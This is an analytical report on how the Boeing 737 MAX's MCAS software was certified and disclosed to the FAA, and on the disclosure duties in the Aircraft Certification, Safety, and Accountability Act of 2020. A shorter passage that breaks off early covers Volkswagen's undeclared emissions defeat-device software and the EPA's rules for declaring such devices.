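In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from 1967, because it thought it had no time to develop a new aircraft. The existing engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing's engineers therefore mounted the new, larger engines higher and further forward.

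The new position changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In a test manoeuvre called a wind-up turn, flown fast and at a high angle of attack, pilots pulling back on the control column felt its resistance decrease. FAA rules require this resistance to change smoothly. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It instead used software, MCAS, to bring the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

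The FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to review the certification. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel's report, found that the aircraft might have failed the handling rules without the software.

Boeing had already used a version of MCAS on a military refuelling tanker. That version read at least two angle-of-attack sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. It had limited power, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column. The version on the two airliners that crashed had none of these safeguards and relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two.

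### The redesign and the safety assessment

In its original form, MCAS on the 737 MAX activated only when speed, angle of attack and G-force were all high. It could move the stabiliser by 0.55 degrees, according to the FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), a notice of proposed rules. The House committee gives the figure as 0.6.

Boeing's test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a version of MCAS that worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as before. This version also had to work at 1g, the load of ordinary level flight, so the G-force condition no longer prevented a single bad sensor reading from setting MCAS off.

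Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to stop a false activation. It assumed that a pilot would need one second to notice the problem and three to react. Since MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, the expected movement was small:

$$0.27 \ \text{degrees per second} \times 4 \ \text{seconds} \approx 1.1 \ \text{degrees}$$

A full activation would take about nine seconds, so the four-second assumption meant that a pilot would interrupt every activation before it was half complete. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four seconds. Three of those seconds came from FAA guidance that goes back to 1968 and was meant for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the fault.

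Boeing had contrary evidence from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in an internal engineering document in 2015 and repeated it through six updates. The House committee found that Boeing never gave the result to the FAA, airlines or pilots, and that no specific rule required it to.

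The assessment also considered only a single activation. If the sensor kept giving a false reading, MCAS could activate again after the pilot countered it, and on the Lion Air flight it did so more than twenty times. Each correction would have looked like the recovery Boeing assumed, even though the fault remained.

There was a further problem with the arithmetic. Boeing classified an MCAS malfunction as "hazardous" at worst, one grade below catastrophic, and the limit for that grade is one in ten million flight hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had multiplied the probability of the malfunction by one in a thousand, for the chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres at the time. With that allowance, a malfunction every 10,000 hours would meet the limit:

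$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$$

The panel said the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests, and using it in a failure calculation was not standard practice. Investigators later concluded that Boeing should have classified the malfunction as catastrophic, which would have required a much more rigorous analysis.

Some people at Boeing had asked about these weaknesses. In December 2015 an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 an adviser to the authorised representatives asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down at once. That same month, an engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot countering MCAS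 could end up "in a large mistrim", with the stabiliser far out of position, as happened on both flights. Like Bert Dunn at Babcock & Wilcox, these employees raised the right concern inside the company, and nobody passed it to the regulator.

### What reached the FAA

The FAA knew MCAS existed. Boeing told the House committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name to American and foreign regulators and had described it as new. Boeing also said it had told regulators that it had extended MCAS to low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the new version work during certification flights.

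Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS so that it would attract less attention. The House committee quotes the minutes of a 2013 meeting at which they raised the concern that presenting MCAS as new could lead to "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to use the name MCAS inside Boeing and to describe it externally as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function that also moved the stabiliser. An authorised representative agreed. The description was technically accurate, because MCAS was part of the speed trim system, but it made a new function look like a revision of a familiar one.

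The Transportation Department's Inspector General found in June 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the March 2016 change to MCAS, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved the level of pilot training said they did not. Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to cover the use of MCAS at low speed. The FAA also received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, while the details, including important assumptions, stayed in internal documents.

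Because the 737 MAX was an amendment to an older approved design, many of its certification documents were revisions of documents for the previous model. The description of MCAS was scattered among them, so a reader would have had to piece together its sensor inputs, limits and purpose. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the documents would not have made FAA technical staff aware of these key details.

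Few people at the FAA were in a position to piece together the information about MCAS, the flight-control software. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's organisation for delegated certification work had about 1,500. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. It at first kept the approval of two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but delegated both to Boeing in the last months before certification. In January 2017 an FAA reviewer rejected one of them because it needed corrections, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing.

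The FAA writes an "issue paper" when a design raises a question that needs special attention. It wrote 88 for the 737 MAX, but none specifically on MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that the FAA would probably have written one if it had known more about MCAS, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way. It also believed that the paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the column. This is a judgement about what FAA engineers would have done, and the panel had doubts about whether the office had enough experienced people, but engineers cannot examine a function if its power and inputs are missing from the documents.

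### How MCAS came to be left out of the manuals

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to move to the MAX after "Level B" training, which consists of lectures, videos or a computer course and does not require a simulator. In May 2013 the chief project engineer listed the effect of MCAS among the risks to that goal. Boeing had also considered a cockpit light to show when MCAS had failed, from which every pilot would have learned that the function existed, but dropped it because the existing Speed Trim warning light would indicate the failure.

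On 30 March 2016, about three hours after the start of the meeting to approve the more powerful MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, emailed an FAA official who dealt with pilot training. He asked permission to remove MCAS from the crew operations manual and training material. Boeing's explanation was that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which fairly described the original design but not the new one. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it. In January 2017, Forkner also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the tables that list the differences between the two models.

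Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that the manuals were meant to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft and to leave out details they would not use. The general argument has some support in *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, which says that one aim of current work is to avoid overburdening pilots with intricate knowledge of systems. Boeing also expected crews to respond to any unwanted movement of the stabiliser, whatever the cause, with an existing procedure for a "runaway" stabiliser. This resembles the nuclear industry's symptom-based procedures, which let a crew act without a diagnosis.

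But such a procedure works only if the crew recognises the symptom. Indonesia's investigators noted that pilots who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim operating normally, although MCAS moved the stabiliser faster. A false sensor reading also produced other symptoms, including a persistent stall warning and different airspeeds and altitudes on the two pilots' displays. Boeing did not allow for a crew dealing with several alarms at once when it made its assumption about reaction time.

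Pilots were also not told that a cockpit alert did not work on some aircraft. The alert was supposed to appear when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it worked only if the buyer had paid for an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Boeing said in May 2019 that its engineers had discovered this in 2017. The company judged that the problem did not affect safety, decided to correct it in a later software update, and told airlines and the FAA only after the Lion Air crash. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it would have indicated a sensor fault.

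### What crews learned between the two crashes

A different Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before the crash. They switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and completed the flight. According to the Indonesian investigators, the crew's written report did not mention that they had switched off the motor or that the stall warning had stayed on. The next crew therefore boarded without knowing how the earlier crew had dealt with the fault.

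After the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both told crews that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the stabiliser push the nose down and directed them to the runaway procedure, but neither mentioned MCAS. On 10 November, after airlines asked for more information, Boeing sent a message that named and explained MCAS. On 30 January 2019, Boeing was still telling the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manuals were valid.

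In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the worldwide fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software was not changed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The crews relying on the interim instructions did not have that estimate.

The Ethiopian crew followed part of those instructions. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, they switched off the electric motor and then could not move the stabiliser with the hand wheel. The engines were still at take-off power, and the force needed to turn the wheel grows with speed and with how far the stabiliser is out of position. The recorded data suggest that the crew turned the motor back on, after which MCAS activated again. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the procedure put more emphasis on using the electric trim to bring the stabiliser back before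 switching the motor off.

The November notices described the aircraft's behaviour and gave a remedy, but the crew also needed to know that the order and speed of the steps mattered. A fuller account of how MCAS worked might have helped them, but it would not have reduced the force needed to turn the trim wheel.

### Concealment, fragmented knowledge or wrong assumptions

The investigators reached different conclusions largely because they looked at different parts of this history. The Joint Authorities Technical Review studied certification documents for about five months and mostly found fragmented information and untested assumptions, and it did not accuse Boeing of deception. The Inspector General also described information that reached some offices but not others, and emphasised that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of Speed Trim.

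Indonesia's final report, in October 2019, attributed the Lion Air accident to a combination of failures, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, the omission of MCAS from manuals and training, a repair shop's miscalibration of a sensor, and weaknesses in the airline's maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. Ethiopia's final report on the Ethiopian Airlines accident, in December 2022, attributed it to repeated MCAS commands that followed false sensor readings, and criticised Boeing's training. The American and French accident investigation agencies agreed that MCAS was central, but objected that the Ethiopian report gave too little attention to the crew's performance.

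The House committee's staff, who had about 600,000 pages of records, many from inside Boeing, came closest to finding concealment. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "culture of concealment" as one of the report's five themes. The staff were more cautious on the central point, writing that it was difficult to know whether the removal of MCAS from the manuals and the failure to disclose the test data were deliberately deceptive or poor judgement.

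The evidence suggests that each piece of information was missing for a different reason. Boeing knew about the ten-second test and did not disclose it, and its employees described MCAS as part of Speed Trim partly to avoid scrutiny. Boeing demonstrated the redesign to some FAA staff while others worked from outdated documents, so the problem there was mainly fragmented knowledge. The assumption that pilots would react within four seconds was false, and FAA guidance had encouraged it. It resembles the assumption behind Boeing's fuselage tests before Aloha 243, but a test had contradicted the four-second assumption.

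Boeing may have broken few disclosure rules. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA office reviewed the certification of MCAS and found gaps in what Boeing had submitted, but the office's draft report identified no "noncompliances". Congress responded in December 2020 with an act that requires manufacturers to give the FAA the kind of information missing from Boeing's submissions.

### The criminal cases

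In January 2021, federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States over what it had told the FAA group that decides on pilot training. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and the government agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. Prosecutors did not charge anyone over the safety assessment or the reliance on one sensor.

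Forkner was the only individual prosecuted. Much of the case concerned messages from November 2016, in which he told a colleague that MCAS was active at low speed in a simulator and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors argued that he then knew MCAS had been changed to operate at low speed and hid this to protect the Level B training goal. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change, that the simulator had been malfunctioning, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him of all four remaining counts of wire fraud. The jury decided only that prosecutors had not proved fraud by Forkner, not whether the FAA had been properly informed. It was difficult to prove what he knew and when, and a duty to disclose only what one knows creates the same difficulty.

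The case against the company took much longer. In January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The Justice Department concluded that May that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because of how an independent monitor would be chosen.

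In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed to drop the prosecution. Boeing would not have to plead guilty, but would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including further compensation for the victims' families and spending on safety and compliance. Many of the families objected. Judge O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, writing that he did not think the agreement served the public interest but had no authority to refuse the government's request. Some of the families then asked a federal appeals court to overturn the dismissal.

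## The disclosure duty in the US aircraft certification act of 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, twenty-one months after the second 737 MAX crash. Section 105 requires the FAA to make the developers of airliners submit certain information about their designs. Most of section 105 is now section 44704(e) of title 49 of the U.S. Code. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX had found that Boeing did not clearly relay important safety information to the FAA, and that no rule required the company to.

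The duty covers anyone who holds or is applying for a type certificate for a large transport aeroplane under part 25, the FAA's design standards for such aircraft since 1965. This includes amended certificates, such as the one for the 737 MAX, but not supplemental type certificates, which approve a change to an existing aircraft and often belong to a company other than its manufacturer. A company that adds an automatic system to another company's airliner under a supplemental certificate therefore has no disclosure duty under section 105.

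### The five categories of safety critical information

The developer must submit:

1. the design and operational details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a safety critical function needed to control the aircraft in flight, or otherwise changes its flight path or airspeed;
2. the same details for the autopilot and the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust automatically, together with their mode annunciations, the signals that show the crew what the automation is doing;
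3. any failure or operating condition that the developer "anticipates or has concluded" would have a hazardous or catastrophic outcome;
4. any handling quality that would break the FAA's rules if software did not correct it;
5. a system safety assessment for each of these automatic systems, and for anything else whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

Most of these disclosures cover how the system behaves, but the item on handling qualities also reveals why the software is there. To comply with it, a developer has to admit that the aircraft would fail the rules without the software. The FAA therefore learns a small part of the design rationale, but not the rejected alternatives, such as the metal vanes that Boeing tried before it settled on MCAS.

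In its proposed rule of January 2024, the FAA explained how it interprets each category. It would treat a function as safety critical if its failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, and its examples include automatic trim and stability augmentation. It names MCAS and the Boeing 777's pitch augmentation as examples of software that corrects handling. It would also change "any" details to "all" details, so that a developer could not choose which ones to submit.

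The category on hazardous and catastrophic outcomes covers only failures that the developer "anticipates or has concluded" would have such outcomes, so a developer that underrates a failure has nothing to submit under it. The categories on automatic systems depend instead on facts about the aircraft, such as whether a system moves the controls without a command. The clause on outcomes uses the word "would", but the FAA says it is meant to bring out potential failure conditions that "could" end this way, and it invited comments on the point. The difference matters because a developer that expects pilots to step in may accept that a failure could destroy the aircraft and still conclude that it would not. Boeing's analysis of MCAS relied on pilots in this way.

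### Changes made during certification

A developer must also disclose any newly discovered information, and any change to the design or analysis, that would "materially alter" what it has already submitted.

The FAA also has to set several milestones during certification at which it will assess whether a change has made a system "novel or unusual". A feature is novel or unusual if the FAA's design standards were written without it in mind and are therefore inadequate or inappropriate for it. The agency then writes a "special condition", a rule that applies to that design alone. The FAA tries to identify such features early, but a function that starts out modest can be made more powerful later, as MCAS was, and the milestones require the agency to check again.

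Section 105(c), which covers new versions of existing aircraft, required the FAA to revise its procedures so that anyone applying to amend a type certificate discloses all new systems, and all intended changes to existing ones, in a single document at the start. It appears as a note under the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates*. Congress gave the agency 180 days to begin the revision and another 18 months to finish it, so the final deadline was the end of 2022. The document need only include what the applicant knows at that point, and the applicant may make further changes later.

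### Who receives the information, and the penalties

Section 105 applies "notwithstanding a delegation". The FAA takes this to mean that developers must send all new submissions and updates to the agency itself, so a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf could no longer be the only recipient.

For pilots, the act requires the FAA to ensure that the flight manual and the crew's operating manual describe how each system that acts without a command operates, and contain procedures for responding if it fails or behaves aberrantly. The act makes no exception for functions that pilots will rarely meet, so a developer could not justify omitting one by saying that it works only far outside normal flight. Leaders of two pilots' unions testified at the House committee's hearings in 2019, and the committee's bill already contained this duty.

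The FAA receives information that Congress did not require the manuals to include, such as the system safety assessment, the list of hazardous failures and the handling faults that software corrects. A pilot would learn from the manuals that a system like MCAS exists, what it does and how to respond, but the act does not expressly entitle the pilot to know that the system depends on one sensor or how many seconds the developer assumed a crew would need to react.

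A developer that knowingly violates these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The FAA must first give notice and offer a hearing. In setting the amount, it must consider how long the developer knew the information without disclosing it, how culpable it was, its earlier violations and the size of its business. The penalty is small for a company that agreed to pay about $2.5 billion over the same aircraft, although each undisclosed item might count as a separate violation. The FAA can also still refuse or revoke the type certificate, which would cost a manufacturer far more.

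Individuals face a separate sanction. The FAA must revoke the airline transport pilot certificate, the highest grade of pilot's licence, of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about the five categories while acting for a developer, and may also fine them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act* (2020), a report on the bill that preceded the act, describes a harsher version in which individuals would also lose the certificate for failing to disclose. Under the enacted version, a technical pilot who stays silent keeps the certificate. Revocation also does not affect the many engineers who do not hold one.

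### The FAA's proposed rule of January 2024

Congress left the FAA to decide the form and timing of the submissions, and the agency's 2024 proposal centres on the certification plan, in which an applicant explains how it intends to show that its design meets the rules. Nearly all applicants already submit one. The FAA would make it compulsory, including for supplemental certificates, and would require it to list the applicable rules, the method of showing compliance with each, the documents to follow, and a schedule with milestones.

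An applicant for a new or amended airliner certificate would then have to add all its safety critical information to the plan. This would be due one year after the application or six months before the requested certification date, whichever came earlier. If $T$ is the number of months between the application and the requested date, the information is due

$$\min(12,\ T-6)$$

months after the application. The six-month limit therefore matters only for programmes shorter than 18 months. An airliner programme can take up to five years, and its developer would have to submit the information after the first of them, when much of the design might still change. The FAA accepts that the early submission will be incomplete and calls it one step in an iterative process.

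Much of the disclosure would therefore come in later updates. An applicant would have three business days from discovery to disclose anything that would materially alter its submission. The FAA defines a material alteration as anything that could affect a showing of compliance, an assumption behind the certification (including assumptions about human factors and training), or the agency's decision on how closely to be involved. The FAA gives the example of a developer that finds an error in a fault tree, a diagram used to calculate how separate faults combine into a failure, and realises that it has misstated the likelihood of a hazard.

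Manufacturers of aircraft already in service would have 90 days after the rule took effect to submit, for each model, all safety critical information they knew and had not already submitted. After that, the three-day limit would apply to them too. They already have to report certain failures, malfunctions and defects, usually within 24 hours, under a rule the FAA first proposed in 1969. Most of those reports are made after something has gone wrong, but section 105 can require a manufacturer to disclose information about an aircraft that has never malfunctioned.

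#### What a manufacturer "knows"

A company has no single mind, so the FAA had to say whose knowledge counts. Under its proposal, a manufacturer knows something if any of the following people know it:

- anyone who does certification work on the FAA's behalf, including the staff of the manufacturer's organisation for delegated work;
- any current manager or responsible agent of the company;
- any employee with authority over certification or involvement in it.

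The FAA's definition of "manager" includes people who manage projects, programmes, risks or safety without supervising anyone. This makes it much wider than the nuclear industry's Part 21, which places its duty on directors and responsible officers. At Babcock & Wilcox, Bert Dunn's warning never reached the officers who could have reported it. Under a definition like the FAA's, a company could not claim to be unaware of a memo written by the head of a safety analysis group.

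The definition still has limits. The FAA says it does not want manufacturers to re-evaluate all the information on designs it has already approved, or to interview former employees. Manufacturers therefore have no duty to investigate, and a fact that only a retired engineer remembers would not count as known. The definition also appears only in the FAA's explanation of the rule, and the draft regulation uses the word "known" without defining it. Finally, the definition does not cover concerns about a weakness that nobody has confirmed. In 2015, an authorised representative at Boeing asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. What that person knew would count under the definition, but a question about a possible weakness would not.

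A further exemption, which matters more for older aircraft, would spare manufacturers from resubmitting information they had already given to an organisation authorised to act for the FAA. For most manufacturers, that organisation is part of the company. The FAA reasons that Congress did not intend "notwithstanding a delegation" to apply to past submissions. A document that Boeing's engineers once gave to Boeing's own certification staff would therefore count as submitted, even if nobody at the FAA had ever read it. The exemption would leave this gap in place for all existing designs, although section 105 closes it for new ones.

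#### Reactions to the proposal

The FAA asked the public about its deadlines, its estimate that the costs would be minimal, and how the new reports might fit with existing ones. In March 2024 it gave people more time to respond (*Disclosure of Safety Critical Information; Extension of Comment Period*, 2024).

Outside the formal process, the aviation consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions criticised the whole approach. In *Legislated Disclosures NOT the answer to better TC applications*, it complained that Congress responds to every prominent crash with a new procedure meant to stop the same fault from recurring. The complaint partly fits the category on handling qualities, which nearly describes MCAS. It fits the categories on automatic systems and safety assessments much less well, because they would also apply to functions whose only similarity to MCAS is that they act without the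 crew.

### Where the rule stands

The FAA has been relying on interim notices. It issued the first in November 2023 and has extended the policy twice, most recently in Notice N 8110.120, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants*, signed on 24 March 2026. In the notice, the FAA asks applicants to mark the safety critical information in their certification plans and to update it at milestones. It also suggests that applicants report a design change still under discussion once the change is more likely than not to become part of the design.

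The notice does not have the force of law, as the FAA states in it. The policy covers only applicants, so it gives existing manufacturers no guidance. No final rule appears in the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, last updated on 15 September 2026, although that list does not seem to include every rule. Congress set a deadline for the single list of system changes but not for the rest of the duty.

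The delay may weaken the penalties. The clauses on submissions and updates require the FAA to impose requirements on developers, and a developer is liable for knowingly violating those clauses. If the FAA fined a company today, the company could argue that it cannot have violated a requirement the agency has not yet imposed. The FAA could answer that its older certification rules already require the same information, but the company might then ask why the FAA did not fine it under those rules.

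The flight manual duty has received even less attention. Neither the draft regulation nor the interim policy that the FAA extended in 2026 mentions manuals. The FAA could carry out this duty when it approves individual manuals, but without a written standard, nobody has settled how much a manual must explain about how a system operates.

### Other changes that affect disclosure

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) notes that Congress had long encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees. The act limits this delegation. Under section 44702(d) of the U.S. Code, the FAA may not delegate the approval of a critical design feature on an airliner, or the review of its safety assessment, until the agency has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human factors. These are assumptions about what people will notice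 and do, such as Boeing's four-second assumption. The FAA must check them even if the developer does not doubt them and so has nothing to report.

The act also made the FAA's review of these disclosures more coordinated. When a company applies to certify an airliner, the agency must now convene a project team that includes its certification and flight standards staff, along with experts in human factors, flight controls and software.

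Section 102 requires manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are formal programmes for finding and controlling hazards. In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's version of the bill, these systems must include a confidential way for employees to report concerns without punishment. This could help engineers whose colleagues set a warning aside, as happened at Boeing and Babcock & Wilcox. The public will learn little from these reports because the U.S. Code's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information* bars the FAA from releasing material it receives under section 102(e).

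Two changes in 2024 affect the documents themselves. In May, Congress required applicants to certify that their design data show compliance with the standards, or that other factors make up for any shortfall. In August, the FAA issued a rule that standardises how developers assess the safety of an airliner's systems, including its flight controls. Until then, the FAA's main guidance dated from 1988 and had no separate "hazardous" grade, although many developers used a later, unofficial draft that did. The proposal that led to the rule also addressed pairs of failures in which the first goes undetected until the second occurs. These changes improve the assessment that section 105 requires developers to submit, whereas section 105 alone would only have changed who received Boeing's flawed assessment.

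### Would the duty have exposed MCAS?

The table below applies the act, and the FAA's proposed deadlines, to the information that was missing when the FAA certified the 737 MAX.

| Missing information | Duty that applies | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A clear description of what MCAS did, its power and its inputs | Details of systems that act without a command | Strong. MCAS moved the stabiliser by itself, so Boeing would have owed the FAA all these details. |
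| The change of March 2016 to low speeds and 2.5 degrees | Material changes, within three business days | Strong, provided that the right FAA staff received the update. |
| The reason MCAS existed | Handling qualities that depend on software | Strong if Boeing accepted that the aircraft would fail without it. |
| The full hazard analysis, including the four-second assumption | System safety assessment, and the FAA's check of human factors assumptions | Fairly strong. FAA engineers would have had the figures to question. |
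| The simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds | Information that would alter an earlier submission, or a failure with a hazardous or catastrophic outcome | Uncertain. |
| The danger of repeated activations | No clear duty to analyse it | Weak. Boeing's assessment did not consider it. |
| Any mention of MCAS in the pilots' manuals | Flight manual duty | Strong. |
| The sensor-disagreement alert that did not work on some aircraft | None clearly | Weak. The alert did not control the aircraft, and Boeing judged that the fault did not affect safety. |

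The disclosure duty would most clearly have helped with the redesign of MCAS. Boeing's programme leaders approved the stronger version on Wednesday 30 March 2016. Under the FAA's proposed deadline, the company would have had to tell the agency by Monday 4 April. Boeing would have struggled to argue that the change was immaterial, because it undermined the existing safety assessment. Mark Forkner also asked an FAA official on 30 March to leave MCAS out of the manuals. Under the duty, that official might have learned within a week that Forkner's explanation was out of date.

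But that depends on who at the FAA read the update. The agency's flight test staff knew about the change but did not pass the information on. Section 105 names the Administrator as the recipient, which in practice means the whole agency, so developers could comply fully by writing to an office that does not pass the update on. In the same way, the NRC came to hold the Davis-Besse data without warning anyone. The project teams reduce this risk by bringing training and certification staff together, but the act does not require the FAA to respond to a disclosure.

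It is less clear whether the act would have required Boeing to disclose the simulator test. The result contradicted a human factors assumption, and the FAA's definition of a material change specifically includes such assumptions. But the clause on material changes covers information that would alter an earlier submission, and Boeing ran the test in 2012, possibly before it would have had to submit anything. If so, Boeing would have had to disclose the result only if it fell into one of the five categories, most plausibly the one on failures that the developer anticipates would be hazardous or catastrophic. The test pilot called the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing concluded that trained crews would respond in time, and it could have argued in good faith that its own conclusion was the one that counted. A requirement to submit all test results bearing on a safety assumption would have avoided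 this argument, as it would have with Merck's drug trial.

Boeing would probably also have disputed whether the clause on handling qualities applied. The clause applies only if the aircraft would have failed the rules without MCAS, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought only that it *might* have. A developer can find out by testing the aircraft with the software switched off, but section 105 does not require this test.

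The milestones would have helped less with MCAS than one might expect, because Boeing could have argued that the FAA's standards already envisaged such a function. Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, which had moved the stabiliser automatically on earlier 737s. Better-informed FAA engineers might still have written an issue paper on MCAS, which needs much less justification than a finding that a feature is novel or unusual.

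### If the FAA already receives most of this

The FAA maintains that the duty changes little. In its 2024 proposal, it said that manufacturers had already submitted much, if not all, of the information while obtaining their certificates, that costs would be minimal, and that the rule involved no new collection of information from applicants or holders. In its March 2026 notice, it went further, stating that developers already provide safety critical information, although they may not label it as such.

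This is partly wrong about the 737 MAX. The FAA never received Boeing's full hazard analysis or the ten-second result, and in its 2024 proposal the agency acknowledged investigators' findings that Boeing had "inadequately disclosed" information about its design. The FAA's argument rests mostly on older rules, especially the one requiring a system safety assessment. Those rules establish what a developer should submit, but the developer could satisfy them by submitting it to its own delegated staff.

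The claim is more accurate for the scattered facts about MCAS that did reach the agency but that nobody put together. A duty to resubmit such information to the FAA itself, in one place and under a clear label, could help a good deal with that problem even if it added nothing new. An engineer who opened a list of every system that moves the controls without a command would have found MCAS on it, with its full 2.5 degrees of movement.

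The list also has to be short enough to read. A modern airliner has many automatic systems, and "all design and operational details" of each could fill thousands of pages. The FAA says it expects existing manufacturers to send little, but it makes no such prediction for new designs. Its cost analysis covers what developers would spend on submitting the information but gives no estimate for the FAA engineers who would have to study it. The House committee's bill would have authorised $27 million a year from 2021 to 2023 to recruit and keep more specialists.

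## Volkswagen's emission software and the duty to declare it

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States from model years 2009 to 2015 with software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the exhaust controls at full strength only during the test. Federal rules required every carmaker to declare such software to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which certifies new cars, and to justify it. Volkswagen left it out of its applications, and the EPA approved the cars year after year. About 482,000 cars in the United States had the software, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The Congressional Research Service gives a reported worldwide figure of 11 million.

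### What a carmaker must list and justify

A carmaker needs a certificate of conformity, the EPA's equivalent of a type certificate, for each group of cars it wants to sell. According to the EPA's *Notice of Violation* against Volkswagen, the application must list all "auxiliary emission control devices" (AECDs). eCFR's *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution* (1999) defines an AECD as any element of design that senses temperature, speed, gear or any other parameter to activate, adjust, delay or deactivate part of the emission controls. Elements of design include software, so code that reduces exhaust cleaning in cold weather is an AECD.

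For each auxiliary emission control device, the carmaker must state what the device senses, what it controls and why it is there. If the device makes the emission controls less effective, the carmaker must justify it in detail and explain why it is not a "defeat device". The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) contained nearly the same wording while Volkswagen was certifying the affected models.

A defeat device is an auxiliary emission control device (AECD) that weakens the emission controls in conditions a driver can expect to meet in normal use. An AECD is exempt if the official tests substantially cover those conditions, if it is needed to protect the vehicle against damage or accident, or if it weakens the controls only as far as starting the engine requires. Emergency vehicles have a further exemption.

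The EPA needs a design rationale because of these exceptions. Suppose two cars reduce their exhaust cleaning on a long climb, one to keep a component from overheating and the other to save fuel. Their behaviour is identical, but only the first could be lawful. Disclosures under the aircraft certification act of 2020 reveal a developer's reasons only incidentally, whereas the emission rules require those reasons in the application.

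A carmaker must list every auxiliary emission control device (AECD) on the car, including any its managers don't know about. If it changes a car already in production, it must notify the EPA when it introduces the change, giving the reason and the effect on emissions. The EPA can also demand the underlying calibrations and algorithms.

As written, this is one of the most complete disclosure duties in any industry. But Volkswagen could not have declared the software and still obtained its certificates, because no exception covers software that exists to pass a test. A company prepared to install such software will therefore leave it off the list. In 1974, Volkswagen paid $120,000 to settle an EPA complaint about the same kind of omission, which alleged that it had not disclosed temperature-sensitive switches on the emission controls of about 25,000 cars.

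### How the software recognised a test

In a laboratory emissions test, a car stands with its driven wheels on rollers while a driver follows a prescribed pattern of speeds. The main American pattern lasts 1,372 seconds, and the regulations list the speed for each second. Publishing the pattern makes results comparable between laboratories, but it also lets carmakers know exactly what the test will look like.

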